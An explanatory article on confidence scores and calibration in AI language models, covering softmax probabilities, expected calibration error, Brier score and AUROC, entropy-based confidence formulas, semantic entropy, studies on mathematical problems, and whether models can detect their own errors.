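# Confidence scores, calibration and whether AI models know when they are wrong

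## What is a confidence score, and when is it calibrated?

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that comes with an answer and should indicate how likely that answer is to be correct. People used such scores long before chatbots existed. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) mentions their use for solar flares, patients' survival, spam and credit approval. AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions on nearly any subject, and their wrong answers can read as smoothly as their right ones. A score that distinguished the two would help people decide whether to act on an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If confidence tracks correctness in only one of them, users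 get a warning about that model's errors but can't distinguish the other model's errors from its correct answers.

### From tokens to a probability for each option

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Given the text so far, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

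$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all four would not change the probabilities.

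Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice testing, uses the example of a question about the most common naturally occurring form of silicon, with the options metallic element, sulfide, fluoride and oxide, labelled A to D. The tester gives the model the question and options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the next-token logits for the four letters. Applying softmax to those four logits gives a probability for each option. The letter with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence score.

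Computing the softmax over only the answer letters can change the score a lot. Suppose that over the whole vocabulary the letter D has probability 0.30, the other three letters have 0.10 between them, and tokens like "The" or "Let", which would begin an explanation, have the remaining 0.60. The raw score for D is 0.30, but rescaled over the four letters it is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Researchers use both versions, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) points out that they often report calibration results for the two under the same name.

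A model's output probabilities are the probabilities it assigns to its possible next tokens, or to a fixed list of options. The 0.75 in the example is the probability that the next token is D, given that it is one of the four letters. Using it as a confidence score means treating it as the probability that D is the right answer, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that these two probabilities match. The four numbers would add up to 1 even if all four options were wrong. A model can also write its confidence out as text ("80% sure"), which researchers call verbalized confidence. Scores from any source can be checked by comparing them with how often the answers are correct.

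### Calibration

Write $c$ for the confidence score of an answer. The score is calibrated, over a stated set of questions, if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c) = c$$

for every value of $c$ that occurs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper from which many machine-learning researchers know the definition, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct.

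Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so it reveals little about any single one. If a model's scores are calibrated, about ten of every hundred answers it gives at 0.9 confidence should be wrong. One wrong answer at 0.9 is therefore no evidence of bad calibration, just as one dry day does not discredit a forecast of a 90% chance of rain. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on a set where it gets 70% right, but the same model is badly calibrated on a harder set where it gets 40% right.

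The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecast probability was 0.80 or more, it rained only about half the time, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

Those forecasts were overconfident, which in this literature means that the share of correct answers at some confidence level is lower than that level. Underconfidence is the reverse, and a model can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another. In everyday speech, people also call somebody overconfident for being sure and wrong on a single occasion.

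A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the observed share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Most models give scores like 0.8713, which may never occur twice, and a single answer is not enough to measure a share. Researchers therefore first sort the answers into bins, for instance ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call this "binning and counting". The points of a calibrated score lie on or near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so a histogram of the scores often accompanies it.

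One model can be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of a 1990s design with a modern 110-layer one on the same 100-class task. The modern network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its lower accuracy.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

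The usual way to sum up a reliability diagram in one number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ the total number of answers. For example, a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The other forty have a confidence of 0.6, and 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

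The model in this example is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. ECE uses absolute values, so it adds the two errors instead of letting them partly cancel. Comparing only the average confidence (0.78) with the overall accuracy (0.74) would give a gap of 0.04, half the ECE. One weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the choice of bins.

The Brier score works on single answers and needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

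$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A correct answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. The hundred answers above score 0.194. Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by reporting anything other than an honest estimate, and squaring the error achieves this. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and its confidence score is $c$, the expected cost is

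$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $c$, and the first is zero only when $c = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, as the constant score below illustrates.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

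The 74 correct and 26 incorrect answers in the running example form 1,924 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 672 pairs, the incorrect one does in 312, and the scores are tied in 940. That gives an AUROC of 0.59, only a little better than guessing.

The table below keeps the same hundred answers and changes only the scores. The second row replaces 0.9 and 0.6 with the accuracies of the two groups. The third row uses the overall accuracy as the score for every answer.

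| Scores on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |

Going from the first row to the second fixes the calibration completely but doesn't change the discrimination, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the case in the third row to distinguish calibration from discrimination. If every answer gets a score equal to the overall accuracy, the ECE is zero, even though right and wrong answers get the same score.

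The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that it equals a miscalibration term, minus a discrimination term, plus a term for how hard the outcomes are to predict. In the example, the miscalibration term is the first row minus the second (0.007), the discrimination term is the third row minus the second (0.005), and the remaining term is the third row itself (0.192). For the original scores, miscalibration raises the Brier score slightly more than discrimination lowers it, so a constant that carries no information about any single answer gets a better (lower) Brier score.

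A score can also rank predictions well even though its values are wrong. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* describes an image classifier that gives half of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, when 80% of the first half and 20% of the second are correct. The classifier is overconfident in both groups, but a user who accepts only the predictions at 0.9 still gets 80% accuracy, compared with 50% overall. The user needs labelled examples to find this threshold. Without them, a user who wanted 80% accuracy and took the scores at face value would accept every prediction, because the average confidence is 0.8, and would get only 50%.

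If a confidence score is calibrated on a set of questions, its average is the accuracy to expect on them, so nobody has to mark the answers to estimate it. Discrimination matters more for deciding which individual answers to trust.

All these measures need only a confidence score for each question and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. Most benchmarks already supply both, but developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

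### New data, and the question behind the number

Setting the scores to the accuracies of the answers being tested guarantees an ECE of zero, as in the second row of the table, but doesn't show how well the same two scores would do on the next hundred questions. A result is out-of-sample if it comes from data that played no part in training the model or adjusting its scores. The new data may come from the same source as the old or from a different one, and good calibration is usually harder to achieve on data from a different source. Guo and colleagues tuned their scores on one set of examples and measured calibration on another, but they assumed that both sets followed the same distribution as the training data, so their results are out-of-sample only for new data from the same source.

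Even if a score's output probabilities match the share of correct answers on questions the developers had never used, this does not by itself show that the model knows when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues introduce calibration by saying that a classifier should indicate when it is likely to be incorrect, but ICLR Blogposts calls calibration "somewhat orthogonal" to a model's ability to detect its own errors. The constant score of 0.74 supports the second view, because anyone with a list of past results could have supplied it without looking at a single answer. Discrimination is closer to what people have in mind, but a score may also rank answers well just because some questions are plainly harder than others, which an outside observer could notice too. Self-knowledge would require the model to have information about its own answer beyond what its output probabilities or such an observer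 would supply.

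## How is confidence computed from output probabilities?

The silicon question used the highest option probability as the confidence score. Developers also use other formulas, which can give very different numbers for the same answer. One example comes from Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe AI. Developers send Jev data and typed questions, and it returns answers with probabilities but writes no text. In the vendor's sample response, which the unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド* reproduces, the question is which team should handle a message from a customer who has tried for three days to connect a Stripe payment account and is losing sales. Jev chooses "technical", with probabilities of 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. It also returns a "confidence" of 0.596, which doesn't match any of the three probabilities.

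### Formulas for a fixed list of options

The top probability, $p_{\max}$, is 0.84 here. Its lowest possible value depends on the number of options $K$: it can't fall below 0.5 with two options, but it can fall to 0.05 with twenty. A rescaled form removes this difference:

$$\frac{K\,p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

The score $(Kp_{\max}-1)/(K-1)$ is 0 when all $K$ options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. In the example, where $K = 3$ and $p_{\max} = 0.84$, it is (3 × 0.84 − 1)/2 = 0.76. If $p_{\max}$ is the true chance of being right, the score also equals the expected mark on an exam question where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $1/(K-1)$ points. In the example, that is 0.84 − 0.16/2 = 0.76.

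Neither formula depends on how the other options share the remaining probability, but the margin partly does. The margin is the top probability minus the second, here 0.840 − 0.159 = 0.681. If billing and sales had 0.08 each, the margin would rise to 0.76 even though the top probability stayed the same.

Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. According to *Entropy methods for the confidence assessment of probabilistic classification models*, its minimum is 0, when one option has all the probability, and its maximum is $\ln K$, when all $K$ options are equally likely. Dividing entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score, $1 - H/\ln K$. In the example, technical contributes 0.146 to the entropy, billing 0.292 and the third option 0.007, so $H$ is 0.446. Since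 $\ln 3$ is 1.099, the score is 0.594. This is far below 0.84 because billing, a moderately likely alternative, contributes twice as much entropy as technical.

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes another way to normalize entropy. Overconfident models rarely produce a nearly even distribution, so in practice the ordinary version never gets near zero. NVIDIA's version replaces $p_{\max}$ with $e^{-H}$ in the rescaled form, which lowers most values. In the example, $e^{-H}$ is 0.64 and the score is 0.46.

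| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | $p_{\max}$ | 0.84 |
| Rescaled top probability | $(K p_{\max} - 1)/(K - 1)$ | 0.76 |
| Margin | $p_{\max} - p_{\text{second}}$ | 0.68 |
| One minus normalized entropy | $1 - H/\ln K$ | 0.59 |
| Exponentially normalized entropy | $(K e^{-H} - 1)/(K - 1)$ | 0.46 |

### Which formula does Jev use?

Only one minus normalized entropy fits the 0.596 in Jev's sample response. It gives 0.594 for the rounded probabilities 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001. Rounding can explain the difference, because distributions that round to those values give results from about 0.591 to 0.598. The rescaled form gives 0.76, and rounding can change that by at most about 0.001.

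However, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rescaled form to Jev's documentation and uses it to compute comparable confidence values for two open-weight models. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* gives no formula. It says that Choice questions, which select an option, and Score questions, which place the data on a rubric, return a confidence. Yes/no questions, which TypeSafe calls Nouls, return only the probability of "yes". AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* describes the confidence as a summary of how concentrated the probabilities are, which would fit any of the formulas.

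The sample response also contains a Score question with levels 0, 1 and 2. Jev's answer is 1.035, the probability-weighted average of the levels, with a confidence of 0.842. The guide doesn't show the probabilities of the levels, and either formula could produce this confidence. Probabilities of 0.035, 0.895 and 0.070 would give about 0.842 by the rescaled form, and 0.002, 0.961 and 0.037 would give about the same by entropy. The sample is good evidence for entropy in one Choice answer, but it is unclear which formula Jev uses for each question type. TypeSafe may use different formulas for Choice and Score, or may have changed the formula between versions.

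The difference can change what a program does. *Jev 図解ガイド* suggests answering a balance enquiry automatically at a confidence of 0.6, but asking for confirmation of a money transfer unless the confidence is above 0.85. If a company used the 0.6 threshold for support messages, the Stripe message would just miss it at 0.596 but pass at 0.76, even though the three probabilities are the same.

### What a formula can't add

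All five scores are fixed functions of the distribution, so anyone who has the three probabilities can compute them without seeing the customer's message. The scores add no information to the distribution and usually discard some.

When there are three or more options, different formulas can rank answers differently because they discard different parts of the distribution. For example, the distribution 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 has a higher top probability than 0.55, 0.45, 0, but a lower entropy score (0.14 against 0.37). With only two options, all five formulas rise and fall with the top probability, so they produce the same ranking and the same AUROC. Judging which ranking is better requires answers with known outcomes. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) computes an entropy-based score from a language model's token probabilities and finds that predictions with higher scores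 were systematically more accurate. This is evidence that entropy can rank answers, but not that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of being right.

At most one of the five numbers in the table can be read as a probability of being correct. If 84% of all answers with exactly the example's distribution are right, the top probability is calibrated on these answers, while the rescaled form is 8 percentage points too low and the entropy score 25 points too low. On these answers alone, the ECEs of those two scores would be 0.08 and 0.25, though the model and its answers are the same. If only 59% were right, the entropy score would match the accuracy, but by coincidence, since its formula does not include correctness.

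For Jev, the top probability is the best candidate for a calibrated confidence score. AI Engineer reports that TypeSafe's stated aim is for the probabilities to be calibrated, and this aim does not cover Jev's separate confidence value. Deußer and colleagues therefore used the top probability to measure the calibration of Choice answers, and used the confidence value only to rank answers.

### Why free text is harder

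A model that writes its answer freely has no list of options to choose from. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This sequence likelihood shrinks as the response gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.60, and a hundred such tokens give 0.006, so a long response can get a low score even when each token is likely. The usual remedy is the length-normalized form, $P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and equals 0.95 in both cases. Programmers often use its logarithm, the average log-probability, instead.

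Length normalization has the opposite weakness, since it can favor long answers. SGLang, a program for running language models, by default chooses the answer option with the highest average log-probability per token. SGLang's *choices methods* warns that this can work badly when an option has many tokens and the later ones are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose the first token of a five-token option has probability 0.1 and the other four have 0.99 each. The geometric mean of these probabilities, which ranks options the same way as the average log-probability, is 0.63. The option therefore beats a one-token option with probability 0.5, although the model would write the short option about five times as often.

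The same average log-probability can also mean different things for different kinds of output. *Improving cascade routing for structured attribute generation with heterogeneous confidence* studied a task where a model fills in a field, such as a product attribute, or abstains. It found that the average separated right from wrong more clearly for filled-in values than for abstentions. Developers often don't have the full probability distribution. Scorio, a software library for combining sampled answers, computes entropy over only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Providers also differ in how they calculate log-probabilities, and for many models the method is unknown, according to Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024).

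A further problem is that the same answer has many wordings. Imagine that a chatbot answers the Stripe question in free text, with these probabilities:

| Response | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Technical support" | 0.420 | technical |
| "The technical team" | 0.250 | technical |
| "Tech support should take this" | 0.170 | technical |
| "Billing" | 0.100 | billing |
| "The billing team" | 0.059 | billing |
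| "Sales" | 0.001 | sales |

The three technical responses still add up to 0.840, but the most likely single response has a probability of only 0.42. The entropy is 1.42 over the six wordings, compared with 0.446 over the three meanings, and one minus normalized entropy falls from 0.59 to 0.21. These scores show lower confidence only because the chatbot has several ways to name the same team.

A real answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so researchers put the same question to the model several times, group the responses by meaning and count the responses in each group. If eight of ten responses mean "technical" and two mean "billing", the agreement is 0.8. This estimates the 0.84 without access to token probabilities, but with only ten samples the standard error is about 0.12. Ten samples would also miss the sales option 99% of the time.

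Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups of responses that share a meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known as a way to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Two responses belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. The method adds up the probabilities of the responses in each group, or counts the responses if token probabilities aren't available, and then computes the entropy of the totals. It is now a standard tool, and CVS Health's software tutorial *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification* includes a ready-made version. In the table above, semantic entropy would be 0.446 if the samples matched the distribution exactly.

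Agreement and semantic entropy are much better suited to free text than the probability of one wording, but they still estimate the model's output distribution. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an agreement of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0.

Reasoning makes the probabilities of the final answer harder to interpret. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the probability of the answer tokens then depends on those steps. Suppose the chatbot first writes, wrongly, that the customer has a problem with an invoice. It may then give "billing" a probability of 0.99, although the average over all the reasoning it could have written is only 0.159. Sampling new reasoning with each answer avoids this problem, but requires generating a full response per sample.

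### Token probabilities in mathematical question answering

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured how much this matters on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the final number. They tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on over two thousand problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer.

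Four of the scores average the token probabilities already computed for the response, either over the whole response or over the answer tokens alone, using the arithmetic or the geometric mean. Two more scores need extra computation. For p(True), the model takes its own answer as input and classifies it as true or false, and the score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The other score uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

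This table gives the ECE for three of the models, with arithmetic means in the two token columns:

| Model and problems | Accuracy | All tokens | Answer tokens | p(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
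| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

Without adjustment, the probabilities of the answer tokens were almost useless as confidence scores. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, their ECE equals the share of wrong answers (0.042 and 0.190), which is what you get if every answer has a confidence of practically 1. By the time the model wrote its final number, it gave that number a probability close to 1, whether or not the number was correct.

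Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens for all 15 combinations of model and problem set with the arithmetic mean, and for 14 of them with the geometric mean. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that add up over the reasoning. When they plotted the running average for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the curves for right and wrong answers started together and then moved apart. The geometric mean, which a few improbable tokens lower more strongly, often did better than the arithmetic mean, especially on GSMHard, where it reduced the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.457 to 0.320.

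The low ECE values on easy problems may still be due in large part to luck. If a score is too high in every bin, its average equals the accuracy plus the ECE. On that assumption, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average whole-response score was about 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.91 on GSMHard and 0.89 on SVAMP, while its accuracy was 0.65, 0.32 and 0.73. The score barely changed when the problems became much harder. A score that stays near 0.9 looks calibrated only where accuracy also happens to be about 0.9. The separating curves are better evidence than the ECE that the reasoning contains some information about errors.

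p(True) had a lower ECE than the answer tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, but made little difference for the other two models in the table. Ma and colleagues also found a cheaper way to compute it. Adding the true-or-false question directly to the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, gave similar calibration and cut the number of extra tokens to process by 88%.

Unlike the formulas for a fixed list, the dropout score compares several versions of the network. The idea goes back to Gal and Ghahramani, who warned in 2016 against treating softmax probabilities as confidence scores. AWS's *Deterministic overconfidence* summarizes their finding that passing a single estimate through softmax gives large probabilities, while passing a range of estimates through it gives lower, more reasonable ones. Ma and colleagues kept the written response fixed, ran the model over it several times with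 dropout on, and compared the distributions for each answer token. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the single runs, then converted it to confidence with a fixed decreasing function. If two runs both give "technical" 0.84 and "billing" 0.16, the disagreement is 0. If one gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other 0.69 and 0.31, the average is the same, but the disagreement is 0.10.

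This score had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. It took about five runs to become stable, and Ma and colleagues had to choose a dropout rate for each model and problem set. The single-response scores had no comparable setting to tune, so the comparison somewhat favours dropout.

Finally, they recalibrated the scores by fitting a function on answers already marked right or wrong. One method was temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant $T$ before softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. In the Stripe example, $T = 2$ would turn 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 into 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02. For the answer tokens, the fitted values ran from 1.67 to 4.48, so every model's distribution needed flattening on every problem set. The other method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. It reduced the answer-token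 ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. Fifty marked answers were often enough, and harder problems needed fewer, because overconfidence shows only in wrong answers. At Qwen3-8B-Thinking's accuracy on GSM8K, about two of fifty answers would be wrong.

The fitted curves did not always work on other datasets or models. For Llama-3.1-8B, an isotonic curve fitted on GSM8K lowered the answer-token ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but a curve fitted on GSMHard raised it on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying Qwen3-4B's GSM8K curve to Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems raised the ECE by 0.458, from 0.166 to about 0.62.

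## What would it take for a model to know when it is wrong?

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and each answer has two confidence scores. Score A is always 0.7. Score B is 0.95 on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 0.325 on the other 40, of which 13 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the share of right answers at each score equals the score. But A, like the constant score of 0.74 in the earlier example, doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, while B gives 27 of the 30 wrong answers the lower score. B's AUROC is 0.86, against 0.5 for A.

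### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates the two: it is 0.21 for A and 0.116 for B. The division of the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the outcomes goes back to Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Forecasters call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of the formula:

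$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\mathrm{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ answers have the score $c_k$, $\mathrm{acc}_k$ is the accuracy in that group, and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the overall accuracy. Lower reliability is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so changing the scores doesn't affect it.

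The table adds a Score C, which sorts the answers into the same groups as B but is too high in both.

| Score | Values in the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.95 and 0.325 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.147 |

C is miscalibrated but still has a better Brier score than A, because its resolution is greater than its miscalibration. A score that was 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would have a resolution of 0.21 and a Brier score of 0. B has a little under half that resolution.

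Miscalibration is also much easier to fix than poor resolution. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that a forecaster can, in the long run, lower the Brier score by the size of the miscalibration term by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Applying this rule to Score C would gradually replace 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.6 with 0.325, turning C into B without anyone reading the questions, but the rule could not turn A into B. The paper concludes that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise and that the Brier score is a better one.

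### Calibration on any sequence

An older theorem shows even more clearly that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the sequence of rainy and dry days. It proves that a forecaster who can randomize the forecasts can bring them as close to the observed frequencies as desired, whatever sequence Nature picks.

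A forecaster cannot guarantee calibration without randomizing its forecasts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an opponent who reacts to each forecast. If the opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

Randomization works because Nature has to choose the weather before knowing which forecast will come out. Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. It has rained on six of the ten days with a forecast of 50%, which is one too many, and on five of the ten days with a forecast of 60%, which is one too few. The forecaster now tosses a coin to decide between 50% and 60%. Rain would improve the record for 60% and worsen it for 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite, so Nature can't choose weather that worsens both. In the long run, the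 gap between forecast and frequency shrinks to about the spacing between neighbouring forecasts, and the forecaster can make that spacing as fine as necessary.

So even a long record of good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster understands anything about the events. But the theorem doesn't show that a calibrated language model lacks such understanding, or that it became calibrated in this way. The procedure needs the outcome of each forecast before it makes later ones, and a model taking a benchmark isn't told between questions whether its answers were right. The guarantee also covers only calibration, and only in the long run, so the forecasts may have no resolution. Score A is the more realistic warning for language models.

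### What calibration is useful for

Calibrated scores can predict average losses as well as accuracy. If every wrong answer costs a company €10, the scores from A and B both correctly predict a loss of €300 per hundred answers.

Calibrated scores also let a user set a threshold from the stakes alone. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining earns nothing. The model should then answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.75. With Score A, it should always abstain, which earns 0 points instead of the −20 it would get by answering everything. With Score B, it should answer the 60 questions at 0.95 and earn 57 − 9 = 48 points. The threshold is the best one for both scores, but B earns more because it discriminates better. ICLR Blogposts makes the same argument about a bank that lends according to its customers' predicted risk of default. If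 the predictions are calibrated but can't distinguish good customers from bad ones, the bank may learn only that it can't make money by lending.

A threshold can work badly when the scores are miscalibrated. If a wrong answer loses only one point, the threshold falls to 0.5. With B's scores, the model still answers 60 questions and earns 54 points, but with C's scores it answers every question and earns 40.

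Good decisions about single cases require more than calibration. The 0.325 in Score B is an average over 40 questions. The model's chance of being right may be close to 0.325 on each of them, or it may be near 1 on 13 and near 0 on 27. The best decision about one question depends on the probability given everything known about that question, and a calibrated score may not match that probability. Jessica Hullman, writing on the blog *Statistical Modeling*, points out that treating a calibrated prediction as the true probability is optimal only for someone with no other information. A doctor who has talked to the patient usually has other information. Hullman also notes that several predictors can be calibrated and still disagree about the same individual, as A and B do when A gives an answer 0.7 and B gives it 0.325. The calibration of both scores therefore does little to help a doctor who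 later has to defend a decision about one patient.

### Uncertainty in the world and ignorance in the model

A model can have a confidence of 0.5 for two very different reasons. If you ask it whether a fair coin will land heads, 0.5 is the best anyone can do before the toss. If you ask which of two obscure towns has more inhabitants, it may also give 0.5, although a reference book would give the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the standard terms aleatoric and epistemic for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, and they include questions that are ambiguous or have several valid answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data or a search could reduce it.

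Calibration metrics don't separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. Suppose a model assigns 0.5 confidence to each of its answers on a hundred coin tosses and a hundred facts it doesn't know. If half the answers in each set are right, both sets have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. Foster and Hart illustrate the problem with weather that alternates between rain and sun. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. If rain were as random as a coin toss, nobody could beat the constant 50% forecast, but here that forecast reflects a failure to notice the pattern. Its calibration score would be the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out whether more information would allow a better forecast.

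The uncertainty term in Murphy's formula also doesn't show whether the questions have definite answers. It is 0.21 whenever a model gets 70% of them right, even if anyone could look up every answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when a model's uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieving information or training further when it is epistemic. But both remedies require a score that reflects the uncertainty. When a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.99 every time, its ignorance doesn't lower its confidence, and such errors are the hardest case for any claim that a model knows when it is wrong.

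### Four tests of self-knowledge

Psychologists use the word metacognition for the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. In their survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no agreed definition for language models. Several lines of research nevertheless suggest four tests for a signal that is supposed to reveal a model's errors:

- **Equal probability:** it separates right from wrong among answers with the same output probability.
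- **Outside predictor:** it does better than a predictor that has no access to the model's internals.
- **Unfamiliar subjects:** it still works on subjects unlike those used to develop it.
- **Behaviour:** it changes what the model does, for instance by making it abstain.

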